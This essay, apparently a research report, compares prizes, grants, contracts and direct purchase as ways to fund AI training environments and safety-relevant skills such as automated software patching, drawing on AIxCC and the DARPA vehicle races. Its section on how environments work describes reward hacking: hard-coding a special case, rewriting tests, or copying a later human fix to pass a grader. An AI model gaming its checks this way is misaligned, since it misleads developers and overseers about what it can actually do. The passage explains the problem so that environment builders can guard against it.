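# Prizes and competitions for building AI training environments and automated skills

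## What inducement prizes and training environments are

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance and pays to whoever meets a stated goal or ranks highest against stated criteria. Windham's *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* gives two early examples. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way of finding longitude at sea, and in 1919 a New York businessman offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, a prize that Charles Lindbergh won in 1927. Sponsors now offer prizes for AI systems with particular skills and for training environments. A training environment consists of the setting, permitted actions and scored tasks that an AI model uses to practise a skill.

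Funders who worry about AI risks care most about safety-relevant skills, meaning those they expect to reduce risk. Examples include patching software, forecasting, and checking the work of other AI models. Whether a skill reduces risk depends partly on who uses it. A program that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, which is one reason to pay for repair as well as discovery.

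### Prizes and other ways of paying

Windham distinguishes inducement prizes from recognition prizes, such as the Nobel Prizes, which honour work already done. A researcher can't build an entry to fit the rules of the Nobel Prize in physics. But a recognition prize can act like an inducement prize when it is awarded every year on known criteria. For example, American companies reworked their quality programmes in the hope of winning the Baldrige Award, which carries no cash.

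Under the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section, a federal agency must publish in advance the subject of the contest, the eligibility rules, the size of the purse and the basis for choosing a winner. It may not announce the contest until the prize money has been appropriated or committed in writing. The White House science office must also report to Congress on why a prize suited each goal better than a grant or contract.

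Economists distinguish push funding, which pays for effort before anyone knows the result, from pull funding, which pays only for results. The economist Heidi Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes* that a research grant is push funding because it subsidises the inputs to research. If the work fails, the funder of a grant has already spent the money, whereas in a prize competition the contestants bear the loss. Contestants also have to cover their own living expenses in the meantime.

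Contracts are harder to place. The U.S. Code's *Using procurement contracts* section tells agencies to use a contract when the main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's own benefit. A contract that pays on delivery is pull funding of a sort, but the buyer has chosen the supplier before the work starts, and usually the method too. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) lists flexibility among several differences: teams on grants and contracts have to stick to agreed deliverables, while contestants can change their approach as long as they still address the challenge. (Challenge Works is a British organisation that has run more than 100 prizes, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

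A bounty is a small fixed payment for each accepted piece of work, usually an item on a published list. Submissions are not ranked, so if ten people complete ten different items, the sponsor pays all ten.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy. In Williams's example, sponsors guarantee to add $15 to the $1 that a poor country pays for each dose of a vaccine, up to a maximum number of doses. They pay only if the vaccine meets a set specification and countries order it. In return, the developer accepts a cap on the long-run price. Several governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines in 2009, and four suppliers made offers. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* mentions newer British commitments in fields including AI hardware.

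Most prizes pay once an entry passes a test, but a prize can also tie payment to use, as the vaccine scheme does. In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator and made most of the money depend on sales. Whirlpool met the technical specification in 1993 but, as Williams recounts, never collected the prize because too few people bought the refrigerator.

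In practice, programmes mix these instruments. John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the longitude problem, lived for years on research grants from the board that administered the prize. Challenge Works ran the modern Longitude Prize, for a rapid test to show doctors whether an infection is bacterial. It paid three rounds of seed funding to promising teams before awarding the £8 million grand prize.

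### First past the post, or best by the deadline

A first-past-the-post prize goes to the first entrant to reach a fixed threshold. The $10 million Ansari X Prize, for example, went in 2004 to the first private team to launch a craft capable of carrying three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. A fixed-deadline contest ranks the entries on a set date and pays the best of them, whatever their quality. Challenge Works describes the deadline format as more common.

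The Loebner Prize, for computers that converse like people, offered both a one-time prize and an annual one. Its founder pledged $100,000 for the first machine whose answers nobody could tell from a human's, and $2,000 each year for the machine that came closest.

A threshold protects the sponsor from paying for a mediocre winner, but the prize may never be won. The modern Longitude Prize stayed open for almost a decade. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia, and nobody ever claimed it. Williams reports one explanation, that the foundation set too many requirements, including 99 percent accuracy at under 25 cents a test. A deadline contest nearly always produces a winner, but judges have to compare unlike entries. In its review of the research on prizes, Challenge Works (2026) associates the threshold format with speed and the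 deadline format with quality and novelty, and warns that the deadline format needs more complex judging. A sponsor who sets a threshold must also guess how hard the problem is, and in AI such guesses quickly become outdated.

### How a training environment works

Much of the recent progress in language models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and changes as a result. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the startups that sell them environments. In their account, an environment in the strict sense consists of the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is the test, program or judge that scores the attempt. Because companies often build and sell these parts together, people also use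 "environment" for the whole package.

Suppose a code repository (a project's files and their change history) contains a calendar program. One of its tests checks how many days February 2028 has. The program returns 28 instead of 29, so the test fails, while forty other tests pass.

The task is to fix the bug. The model may open and edit files and run commands and tests inside a sealed-off copy of the project. When the model stops, the grader runs every test and scores the attempt 1 if the failing test now passes and the other forty still do, and 0 otherwise.

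The training software has the model attempt the same task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. If two out of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. A widely used method called GRPO works roughly like this, although it also scales the differences by how spread out the scores are. The model gets better at fixing bugs over thousands of tasks.

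If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. Buyers therefore care about a task's difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a task to yield at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

The arithmetic also has a weakness, because it strengthens whatever scored 1. The model could add a line that returns 29 whenever the year is 2028 and leave every other leap year wrong. It could rewrite the test, if the environment allows that, or copy the human developers' later fix from the repository's history, a trick that one researcher described to Barber and Denain. These are all examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. Interviewees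 consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

Developers can also use the same package to benchmark a finished model, by running it through the tasks and counting the passes, or to collect successful attempts as examples for another model to imitate. Training is still the main use. An employee of one environment startup estimated that requests for training outnumber those for benchmarking by 10 to 20 times.

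### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest for cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and patch software vulnerabilities on their own. DARPA (2023), the US Defense Department's research agency, launched it in August 2023, and ARPA-H, the equivalent agency for health, joined in March 2024. Contestants' systems worked on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 42 entrants. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced the field to seven, whose systems ran in the final for about 143 hours without human help. Several of these researchers come from institutions that fielded finalists, but they worked from the organisers' database.

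The results appear in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), published on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, took $3 million for second place, and Theori, an American and South Korean team, $1.5 million for third. Between them the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. (DARPA at first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it.)

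Published totals for the prize money differ. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) listed $18.5 million in prizes at the launch. Four months later, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) listed $29.5 million. The whole difference came from DARPA raising the number of $2 million semifinal prizes from five to seven and adding seven $1 million prizes for small businesses. In March 2025, DARPA (2025) gave the total as "more than $29 million". DARPA (2024) also announced a $20 million contribution from ARPA-H, but this covers both prizes and help with adoption afterwards, so it cannot simply be added to the total. At the final, the two agencies offered a further $1.4 million to teams that build their technology into software that matters to critical infrastructure.

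Although DARPA called the small-business money prizes, in economic terms it was push funding. DARpA had first planned to support these companies through an ordinary small-business research programme. DARPA (2024) reported that a panel instead awarded the prizes in March 2024, based on written descriptions of systems that the companies proposed to build. These awards made up almost a quarter of the $29.5 million. Team Atlanta and Theori were not among the seven companies that received them, four of which reached the final.

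### Paying for a system and paying for an environment

AIxCC paid for skilled systems, and the public received working software because DARPA made finalists agree to release their systems as open source. Prime Intellect, an AI company, pays for environments. Its bounties cover, among other things, new versions of well-known benchmarks, AI research exercises such as training a small language model as fast as possible, and tasks drawn from textbook questions. The sponsor gets material for training or measuring a skill, not the skill itself. The value of that material depends on whether the grader is sound and whether anyone uses it.

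The two purchases overlap, because running a contest for systems requires building something very like an environment. In AIxCC, each task was a piece of software to examine, sometimes the whole code and sometimes only a recent change. The surroundings were a cloud computing account with an $85,000 budget and $50,000 of credits for language models, and teams could not intervene after starting their systems. A system could submit an input that made the software crash, a patch, a verdict on a warning from another tool, or a bundle linking findings about the same flaw. The grader was a formula that gave more points for patches than for discoveries. The organisers also checked the patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair.

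Reinforcement learning uses scores to update a model's weights directly, whereas in AIxCC engineers made the changes to their systems. DARPA ran three unscored rounds before the scored one and gave each team the data from its own system's runs so that the team could improve the system for the next round. Contestants who learn from a scoring formula can start optimising for the formula at the expense of its purpose, much as a model can. The organisers are releasing the challenges and infrastructure along with the systems, so developers will have much of what they would need to train or test a model on the same skill.

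### When a prize is worth using

A funder seeking AI systems that patch software, or environments for training them, has alternatives to a prize. It can give a grant to a team it trusts or buy environments from a vendor. It can also wait, since general-purpose models keep improving and may acquire the skill anyway. The main benefit of funding the work is therefore getting a useful skill some months or years earlier than it would otherwise have appeared.

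In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes suit problems when it is hard to predict who will solve them and easy to verify a solution. He is hopeful about prizes for hardware that verifies how people use computing power, but pessimistic that anyone could write a precise enough goal for AI alignment as a whole. This is a sensible starting point, but it is an argument about incentives and needs testing against what contests have produced. Even Challenge Works, whose business is running prizes, concedes that few studies have convincingly shown what would have happened without one. When should a funder who wants safety-relevant skills to arrive early use a prize?

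## The case for prizes

A funder who gives a grant has to choose a recipient before the work begins. Delaney points out that applicants know things about their own chances of success that they can't easily prove, so the funder is partly guessing. With a prize, the funder doesn't need to guess, because people who believe they have a good approach enter and the funder judges what they produce.

The economist Brian Wright modelled the choice between grants, prizes and patents in 1983. According to Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, he found that each can be best, depending on what the funder knows. Prizes and patents work better than grants and contracts when research costs are uncertain. A prize is better than a patent when the funder knows enough about the invention's value and cost to set a sensible reward. Some safety work fits these conditions fairly well. A foundation may not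 know which technique will produce a good automatic patcher, and a patent is little use to an inventor whose work mainly benefits other people. But the foundation still has to put a price on the result, which a market would otherwise do.

Prizes shift the risk of failure to contestants. A famous prize also attracts more work than the money alone would justify, because winners gain reputation. Delaney half-jokingly suggests a billion-dollar "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award", after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He accepts that publicity is a drawback in sensitive areas, and that prizes give rivals a reason to hide their findings and repeat each other's work. In response, he proposes smaller prizes along the way for partial results, or even for promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they learned.

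### Paying later

Delaney also thinks prizes suit the new philanthropists whose money comes from AI. If their investments grow quickly, a prize paid in a few years costs them much less than a grant paid today. He suggests waiting could more than double the value of their money.

According to a reply printed under his post, delaying a prize saves money only if the funder expects higher returns than the contestant does. Suppose everyone can double their money in a year. A £2 million prize due in a year then costs the funder only £1 million today, but it is also worth only £1 million today to the contestant, so the funder gains nothing from the delay.

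That condition may often hold. Someone with early shares in an AI company can hope for returns that a graduate student can't get. If the funder expects to double its money in a year and the student expects to earn 10 percent, a £1 million prize due in a year costs the funder £500,000 today and is worth about £909,000 to the student. But a student who has to borrow to pay the rent will care much more about having money now. Contestants must also believe the prize money will still be there. Delaney recommends a funding body with very little risk of bankruptcy, which is hard to combine with leaving the money in volatile AI shares.

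Waiting might also reduce the work experts must do to judge entries. Assessing grant applications takes up the time of the few people who understand the field, and Delaney expects that more advanced AI could help assess prize entries later. This works only if contestants have some idea of what a future judge will reward. If they know too precisely, they may write for the judge instead of solving the problem, a danger Delaney also sees with expert panels.

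### Why a few months could matter

Getting a useful skill slightly early could be worth paying for. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that when AI is improving quickly, a few months can separate very different levels of capability. A small speed-up can therefore change the order in which capabilities arrive.

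Suppose AI systems that can break into hospital networks would arrive in March, and systems that can repair those networks would arrive in June. Bringing the repair systems forward by four months would put them in place a month before the attack systems instead of three months after. Forethought adds that an improvement can be worth having even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete, as long as it helps during a critical period.

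Forethought expects that a funder could save only weeks or months on applications that companies already want to build, but many months or even years on those with weaker commercial incentives. Its suggested methods include collecting specialised data, building ways to score performance, and persuading AI companies to devote computing power to useful applications. It mentions prizes only once, saying that when good data is the bottleneck, a prize for better benchmarks might be more valuable than collecting the data directly. Its argument therefore supports whichever method is fastest, which may not be a prize, since the AIxCC competition took two years.

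Williams cites an estimate by Berndt and colleagues of what an advance market commitment for a malaria vaccine would cost per year of healthy life saved. The cost would be about $23 if the commitment brought both the vaccine's development and its use in poor countries forward by ten years. If it brought development forward by only one year and use by two, the cost would still be below $100, a common threshold for good value in the poorest countries. A similar calculation for AI safety would depend on a very rough estimate of the harm that each month of delay causes.

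### The DARPA vehicle challenges

Advocates of prizes, including Delaney, often cite DARPA's races for self-driving vehicles. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. To speed up development, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert in under ten hours, with no human help after the start.

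*Scientific American*, which DARPA (2006) quotes in a report to Congress, wrote that DARPA had expected about half a dozen teams. DARPA received 106 applications. Fifteen vehicles attempted the course on 13 March 2004, and none won the prize money. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about seven miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. One vehicle crashed into a fence, another went into reverse after encountering some sagebrush, and some didn't move.

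Nobody finished DARPA's first race. The agency's director, Tony Tether, said in Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) that this hadn't mattered, because the aim was to interest people in the field. He had a motive to say so, but people were interested. DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million, and 195 teams applied for the second race, 160 of them new.

DARPA cut the field in stages. Teams sent in five-minute videos, staff visited 118 of them to watch their vehicles drive a short test course, and 43 went on to an eight-day qualifying event at a California speedway. Each of the 43 had to write a technical paper, which DARPA published so that the others could learn from it. Twenty-three vehicles started the 132-mile race on 8 October 2005. Five finished, four within ten hours, and all but one of the 23 went farther than any vehicle had in 2004. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes,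 about 11 minutes ahead of a Carnegie Mellon vehicle.

The two courses were different, so Stanford's tests on the old course measure progress better than these results do. The team formed in July 2004, and by December its car could drive the first 8.5 miles, slightly farther than any car had gone in the first race. In July 2005 it drove the whole course apart from the public roads, but it failed six times, and any one of those failures would have ended a real race. It won the second race less than three months later.

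#### What the route file left out

Two hours before the 2005 race started, DARPA gave each team a file listing 2,935 points along the route, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. As Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues explain in *Stanley* (2006), the vehicles therefore had to find the road within the corridor and avoid obstacles, but didn't have to plan a route across the desert. They also didn't have to deal with moving traffic, because DARPA paused the slower vehicle whenever one overtook another.

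DARPA had also told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course, so Stanford adapted a standard Volkswagen and concentrated on software. The main difficulty was seeing far enough ahead to drive fast, because Stanley's lasers measured the ground accurately only out to about 25 metres. The software used the lasers to identify safe ground nearby, learned what that ground looked like through a camera, and then searched the rest of the camera's view for similar ground. It relearned this about eight times a second as the terrain changed. Thrun and colleagues attribute many of their advances to the need for speed, which was part of the prize's rules.

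Team Overbot had prepared for a different kind of course. Its *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005) describes a six-wheeled vehicle, chosen because the team feared getting stuck in sand dunes or mud. The 2004 course ran mostly along dirt roads, and the team wished it had used a Jeep. It also stopped using its database of road maps, since the points in DARPA's file already followed the roads closely. According to Team Overbot, a rival called Team DAD privately admitted that in 2004 it had just followed the line between the points as precisely as possible.

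DARPA provided much less guidance in the 2007 Urban Challenge. Teams received a digital street map 24 hours ahead and a list of checkpoints on the day, so each vehicle had to choose its own route. The vehicles had to cover 60 miles in six hours on streets shared with other traffic, and DARPA gave time penalties for dangerous or incorrect driving. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won. By running several contests, DARPA could add the parts of driving that its earlier rules had left out, which it couldn't have done with a single large prize.

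#### What lasted

The people who took part mattered most. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to start Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, later led it. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. That was sooner than some contestants had expected. In August 2005 Team Overbot, which had already halved its spending, warned that commercial success might be decades away, since automatic aircraft landing had taken half a century to go from first demonstration to large-scale sales.

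Team DAD's vehicle came twelfth in DARPA's 2005 race and won no prize, but it carried what may have been the most useful piece of equipment there, a rotating 64-beam laser sensor that the team had built. The team's founders owned a company called Velodyne, which sold the sensor to other teams for the 2007 race, and sensors of this kind became common on experimental self-driving cars.

The military results were more modest. DARPA (2014) cited an unmanned vehicle that Oshkosh, the truck maker behind the fifth-placed entry in 2005, had developed for the Marine Corps. It also mentioned continuing work by TORC Robotics, one of the six finishers in 2007. A year before the deadline, the military was still far from having a third of the fleet unmanned.

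#### How well the races fit the argument

The races attracted outsiders, and a team backed by a Louisiana insurance company finished fourth in 2005. But the first three places went to Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which already had strong robotics groups. If DARPA had instead given a grant to the best team of 2004, the money would have gone to Carnegie Mellon, whose two vehicles came second and third the following year. The grant would have missed Stanford, the 2005 winner, which had no team at the time of the first race. It might still have paid for a vehicle that could finish, if Carnegie Mellon would have worked as hard without a rival.

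DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 race, on top of the $2 million prize, and more than 200 people worked on the final two weeks of preparation. A sponsor has to pay most of those costs even if nobody finishes.

The teams also drew on earlier public spending. DARPA barred them from charging their expenses to government contracts, but Team Overbot complained that several rivals had members with government funding for robotics research. It argued that entering was a sales expense for those teams, because even a losing vehicle might help them win more government work.

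Still, DARPA's $9.8 million attracted a lot of effort. The 43 teams at the qualifying event had more than 1,000 members in total, many of whom gave up much of their own time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the literature on prizes, guesses with 80 percent confidence that the average prize of at least $100,000 draws in two to ten times its value in private money, but it based that range on published examples it hadn't checked.

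Estimates of how much teams spend relative to the purse vary widely, even for the same contest. Challenge Works reports that teams spent over $100 million pursuing the Ansari X Prize, or ten times the purse, while another estimate in Rethink Priorities' collection is 40 times. People are also more likely to study successful prizes than forgotten ones. A high multiple is partly a cost, since much of the money goes into losing entries, and the teams might have spent some of it on similar work anyway.

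### Whether prizes cause innovation

Delaney concedes in a footnote that a prize may go to work that would have happened without it. Williams considers this the central problem in judging prizes. Sponsors eventually awarded nearly all of the roughly 200 prizes on a list compiled by the consultancy McKinsey, but this doesn't show what inventors would have done otherwise. Her example is the $10 million Archon X Prize for sequencing human genomes quickly and cheaply. Several firms were already investing in better sequencing when the X Prize Foundation announced the prize. The foundation cancelled it in 2013 because it had decided that the industry was moving toward that goal without a prize.

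The most careful attempt to measure the effect of inducement prizes is *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), which studied farm machinery contests run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. The contests drew 15,032 entries, and the society made 1,986 awards. It announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would reward, and its engineers tested the entries, often on working farms. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well enough, and the following year they gave it to an improved American machine.

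The researchers sorted patents for farm technology into 12 categories and tested whether a category produced more patents in years when the society offered prizes for it, after allowing for trends within each category and for events that affected all of them in a given year. The society might have offered prizes for whatever was already booming, which would bias this comparison. The years from 1856 to 1872 offer a fairer test because the prizes followed a three-year rotation: machines for tillage and drainage, then for growing and harvesting crops, then for preparing crops and animal feed. Booms that arose for other reasons were unlikely to follow the same schedule.

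Over the whole century, the researchers found no clear effect on patents. In the rotation years, each extra medal was associated with about 8 percent more patents, while a doubling of prize money was associated with less than 1 percent more. On average, the cash covered only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine, and manufacturers seem to have wanted the advertising. When the researchers counted only patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that the invention had some value, an extra medal was associated with 18 percent more patents, but this estimate weakened once they accounted for prize money.

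Brunt and colleagues found no sign that the prizes just moved inventors from one kind of machine to another. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the contests, perhaps because the prizes showed where farmers wanted better machines. But they concede that contestants may have patented some ideas only because they were about to display them to competitors. Some may also have held an invention back until the year of the contest for that kind of machine. This is a concern because the effect on patents is clear only in the years when inventors could predict the timetable.

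Rethink Priorities found no other study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, and it doubted that findings about farm machinery apply well to modern technology. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of Royal Society of Arts awards, found that inventors with marketable ideas usually chose patents instead.

Research on modern contests mostly measures outcomes other than inventions. In a 2021 dissertation that Rethink Priorities reviewed, Sigurdson compared researchers who took part in DARPA's 2005 robot race with similar researchers who didn't. Over the next ten years, participants had 31 percent more co-authors a year than non-participants and were more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. This fits the view that the race built a community, although the people who entered may already have been about to collaborate more widely.

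The closest thing to a proper trial of prizes in software is an experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani, which Williams describes. More than 500 programmers worked for ten days on an algorithm problem from NASA, in groups randomly assigned to compete for $1,000 or for no money. The cash nearly doubled performance and had the largest effect on the most skilled programmers. Money made much more difference here than it had for Victorian inventors. But NASA had already defined the problem, and the researchers could score the answers objectively. The experiment also compared cash contests only with contests for no money, so it doesn't show whether $1,000 in grants or wages would have worked better.

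## The case for grants, contracts and direct purchase

Much of the case for paying grants or wages instead of prizes depends on who would enter a contest and how many would enter.

### Who can afford to enter

Suppose a sponsor offers a prize of V for the best automatic patching system built by a deadline. Each of n equally good teams would have to spend c to build one. A team's chance of winning is 1/n, so its winnings average V/n, and it should enter only if V/n exceeds c.

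Suppose the prize is $4 million and each team spends $500,000 to compete. If seven equally matched teams enter, each can expect to win about $571,000 on average. An eighth team would reduce that to $500,000, so it has nothing to gain by entering. The seven teams spend $3.5 million between them. Total spending grows with the prize but never exceeds it. If the sponsor doubles the prize to $8 million, 15 teams enter and spend $7.5 million.

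On these assumptions, a prize buys less work than direct funding. The sponsor pays $4 million for $3.5 million of effort, and the same money could have covered the full costs of eight teams. Teams together spend more than the purse only if they have some other reason to enter. Contestants for the Ansari X Prize together spent about ten times the purse, so they must have wanted the publicity or future business, or overestimated their chances. An obscure safety contest offers much less publicity.

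Each extra team also adds less to the chance of success than the one before. Suppose every team has an independent 30 percent chance of building a usable system. The chance of getting at least one is then 66 percent with three teams and 92 percent with seven. The seventh team costs as much as the first but adds less than four percentage points. A funder that needs only one usable system might prefer to pay three teams $1.5 million and spend the rest elsewhere. It would then have to choose the teams well and make sure they did the work, which are the two problems that prizes are supposed to solve.

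The calculation is worse for poor teams. Suppose they must spend the money two years before the sponsor awards the prize. A company that could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere gives up about $551,000 by spending $500,000 on its entry, so entering is still just worthwhile. A startup that borrows the $500,000 at 20 percent a year will owe $720,000. It would need an 18 percent chance of winning to justify entering, but the average team in a field of seven has a 14 percent chance. A team that can't borrow at all can't enter, however good its idea is. Six of the seven teams will also get nothing, and three people who have put their savings into an entry can't write off $500,000 the way a large company can.

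Some historical evidence suggests that prizes favour people who already have money. In *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System* (2014), the economic historian Zorina Khan compared prize winners with patent holders in nineteenth-century America. The prize winners typically came from more privileged classes, judging by wealth and occupation.

### Repeated work and lost time

Delaney concedes that rivals for a prize may repeat each other's work and hide their findings. Challenge Works explains that, in Wright's model, the teams together can spend more than the winning solution is worth, and a bigger prize makes this worse. Wright therefore recommends a grant or contract for predictable work that is very likely to succeed. If almost any competent team could do the job, extra entries add nothing.

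Some of the work of building training environments is like this. Turning a well-known benchmark into an environment takes care, but the method is clear enough that it doesn't need dozens of independent attempts. Building a cyber reasoning system was less predictable in 2023, so there was more reason to try several approaches, even though the seven AIxCC finalists each had to build a complete system for the same job.

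A security researcher who spends a year on a losing entry could have spent it on other safety work, and a sponsor who doesn't pay for that year may not account for the lost work. In autumn 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours on a study of a possible large prize for AI alignment, and was concerned that offering very high salaries might be better. A salary buys close to full-time work, whereas a contest may get ten hours of someone's spare time. Paying salaries also avoids the work of running a contest.

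The study's middle estimate was that a prize would attract about 175,000 hours of research. If a $100 million purse were enough to attract them, the research would cost about $570 an hour. The same money could employ about 88 people for a year at $1.1 million each. The estimate of hours is very rough because it starts from a guess about how long mathematicians have spent on the Millennium Prize Problems. The comparison also assumes that somebody wins. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the expected cost would be $57 an hour, although much of the research would probably be unsuccessful.

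### Khan's historical critique

In Khan's American data, prize awards were largely unpredictable and unrelated to signs of an invention's value, such as its commercial success. Inventors who can't predict what the judges will reward have little reason to change their work in response to a prize.

*Prestige and Profit*, a study of the Royal Society of Arts, reports that the society concluded its prizes had done little for technological progress or industrialisation. The society called its efforts "futile", blamed its hostility to patents, and switched from offering inducement prizes to lobbying for a stronger patent system.

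This is a serious warning about prizes for things that people will pay for. It is a weaker argument for grants, because Khan usually prefers patents and a working market, which offer little to people whose safety work mainly benefits others. She accepts that prizes may help where markets fail, as with medicines for tropical diseases. A modern software contest can also publish its scoring formula, which makes the result more predictable than a Victorian committee's verdict.

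But a formula also gives contestants little reason to work on anything it leaves out. In a 2018 model summarised by Challenge Works, Galasso, Mitchell and Virag suggest letting winners keep their patents as a remedy. The prize then rewards what the sponsor can measure, while customers pay for qualities that are hard to write into rules, such as ease of use. DARPA gave up part of this remedy in exchange for wider access when it required AIxCC finalists to release their systems as open source. The teams could still sell their expertise, but anyone could use the software without paying them.

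### Promising the winner more work

Another remedy is to offer the winner a contract. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, model a public buyer that needs one firm to invent something and the same firm or another to put it into use. The buyer can observe the invention's value but not the inventor's effort. It can reward a good invention by paying cash or by favouring the inventor when it awards the follow-on contract.

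If the buyer knows what the follow-on work would cost each firm, it does better to pay the inventor a cash prize and hire the cheapest firm. But usually only the firms know their own costs, and the firm that wins the contract makes some profit from that knowledge. The buyer can shift part of this profit to the inventor.

Suppose the inventor and one rival bid to install a patching system in a group of hospitals. The lower bidder wins, and the buyer pays it the higher bid. One firm's cost is $900,000 and the other's is $1 million, and the inventor is equally likely to have either cost. The buyer pays $1 million either way. The inventor makes a $100,000 profit half the time, or $50,000 on average.

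Now the buyer gives the inventor a $50,000 credit in the bidding. When the inventor is cheaper, it receives $1.05 million. When the rival is cheaper, it has to beat the inventor's bid minus the credit, so it receives only $950,000. The buyer still pays $1 million on average, but the inventor's average profit rises to $75,000. With a cash prize, the same increase would cost the buyer $25,000.

The credit does harm when the two costs are close. If the inventor's cost is $1 million and the rival's is $970,000, the credit gives the work to the more expensive firm. With a small credit, such mistakes are rare and cost little. Che and colleagues conclude that the buyer should use the contract as its main incentive and add cash only when an invention is especially valuable. Any cash should all go to one firm. In the main version of the model, the buyer puts the inventor at a disadvantage in the bidding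 when the invention is poor.

Governments already do some of this. Chile and South Korea give a firm that proposes a public project extra points when it bids to carry out the project. The US Congress has widened the Defense Department's power to move from a prototype to a production contract without a new competition.

The "contract" in the title means work that follows a successful invention. Like the prize, it is pull funding, so none of this supports paying before the results are in. Such a contract also requires a buyer with work to offer. A hospital network that will run a patching system for years can promise the winner a contract, but a foundation that only wants the system to exist usually can't.

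The model is more helpful to grant-makers on duplication. It may be best to motivate only one firm if different firms would produce much the same result, but when results could vary widely, several attempts raise the chance that one will be very good. A funder therefore needs some idea of how uncertain the results are before deciding how many teams to support.

### Buying environments to order

A funder who wants training environments can also buy them, as AI companies do. The sellers include specialist startups and older data companies such as Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. The older companies can quickly find people to write tasks, an advantage one founder pointed out to Barber and Denain.

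In early 2026, most of the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A very complex software engineering task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Sellers charged extra if they had to build a copy of an application for the model to use. A copy of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack. Contracts often came to six or seven figures a quarter. Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year, so these prices are best taken as a rough guide.

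The size of the market is harder to estimate. According to a news report that Barber and Denain cite, Anthropic discussed in 2025 spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and that this spending would grow three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring it to only $450 million. The two figures may measure different things, since Anthropic also builds environments itself.

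One reason AI developers buy training environments from outside vendors is that copying websites takes a lot of routine engineering, which can be slow for them to do themselves, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. But if they keep the work in-house, they avoid paying the vendor's margin and don't reveal what they are training their models to do.

A contract suits a product that needs repeated correction, because the buyer and seller can check for reward hacking together. If the buyer trains a model on sample tasks and finds a trick that fools the grader, it can send the tasks back to the seller to fix. In a contest, the judges usually find such tricks after the deadline, when the builder no longer has a reason to fix them.

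A contract doesn't guarantee quality, though. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. One researcher worried about contractors who used language models to do the job. Another complained that many sellers offer hastily generated copies of websites that are too buggy to be useful.

Bad tasks are expensive even at a low price, because developers also pay for the computing needed to train on them. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that cost at about $2,400 per task, so a developer that saves $1,000 by buying a worse task may waste more than twice that amount. This also matters to anyone who plans to give environments away, since a developer would still spend about $2,400 to use each free task.

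#### The price of making an environment public

Sellers charge about four to five times as much for an exclusive deal as for a non-exclusive one, according to two founders. One likely reason is that sellers can't then sell the same work to other developers.

A public funder usually wants every developer to have the environment. But publishing an environment stops the seller from charging other customers, so the funder should probably expect to pay something like the exclusive price. At ordinary prices, $1 million buys between 500 and 5,000 tasks. At four to five times those prices, it buys between 100 and 1,250. That is still a useful number, and the funder can specify the skill in advance instead of hoping that contestants choose it.

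### What AI companies already pay for

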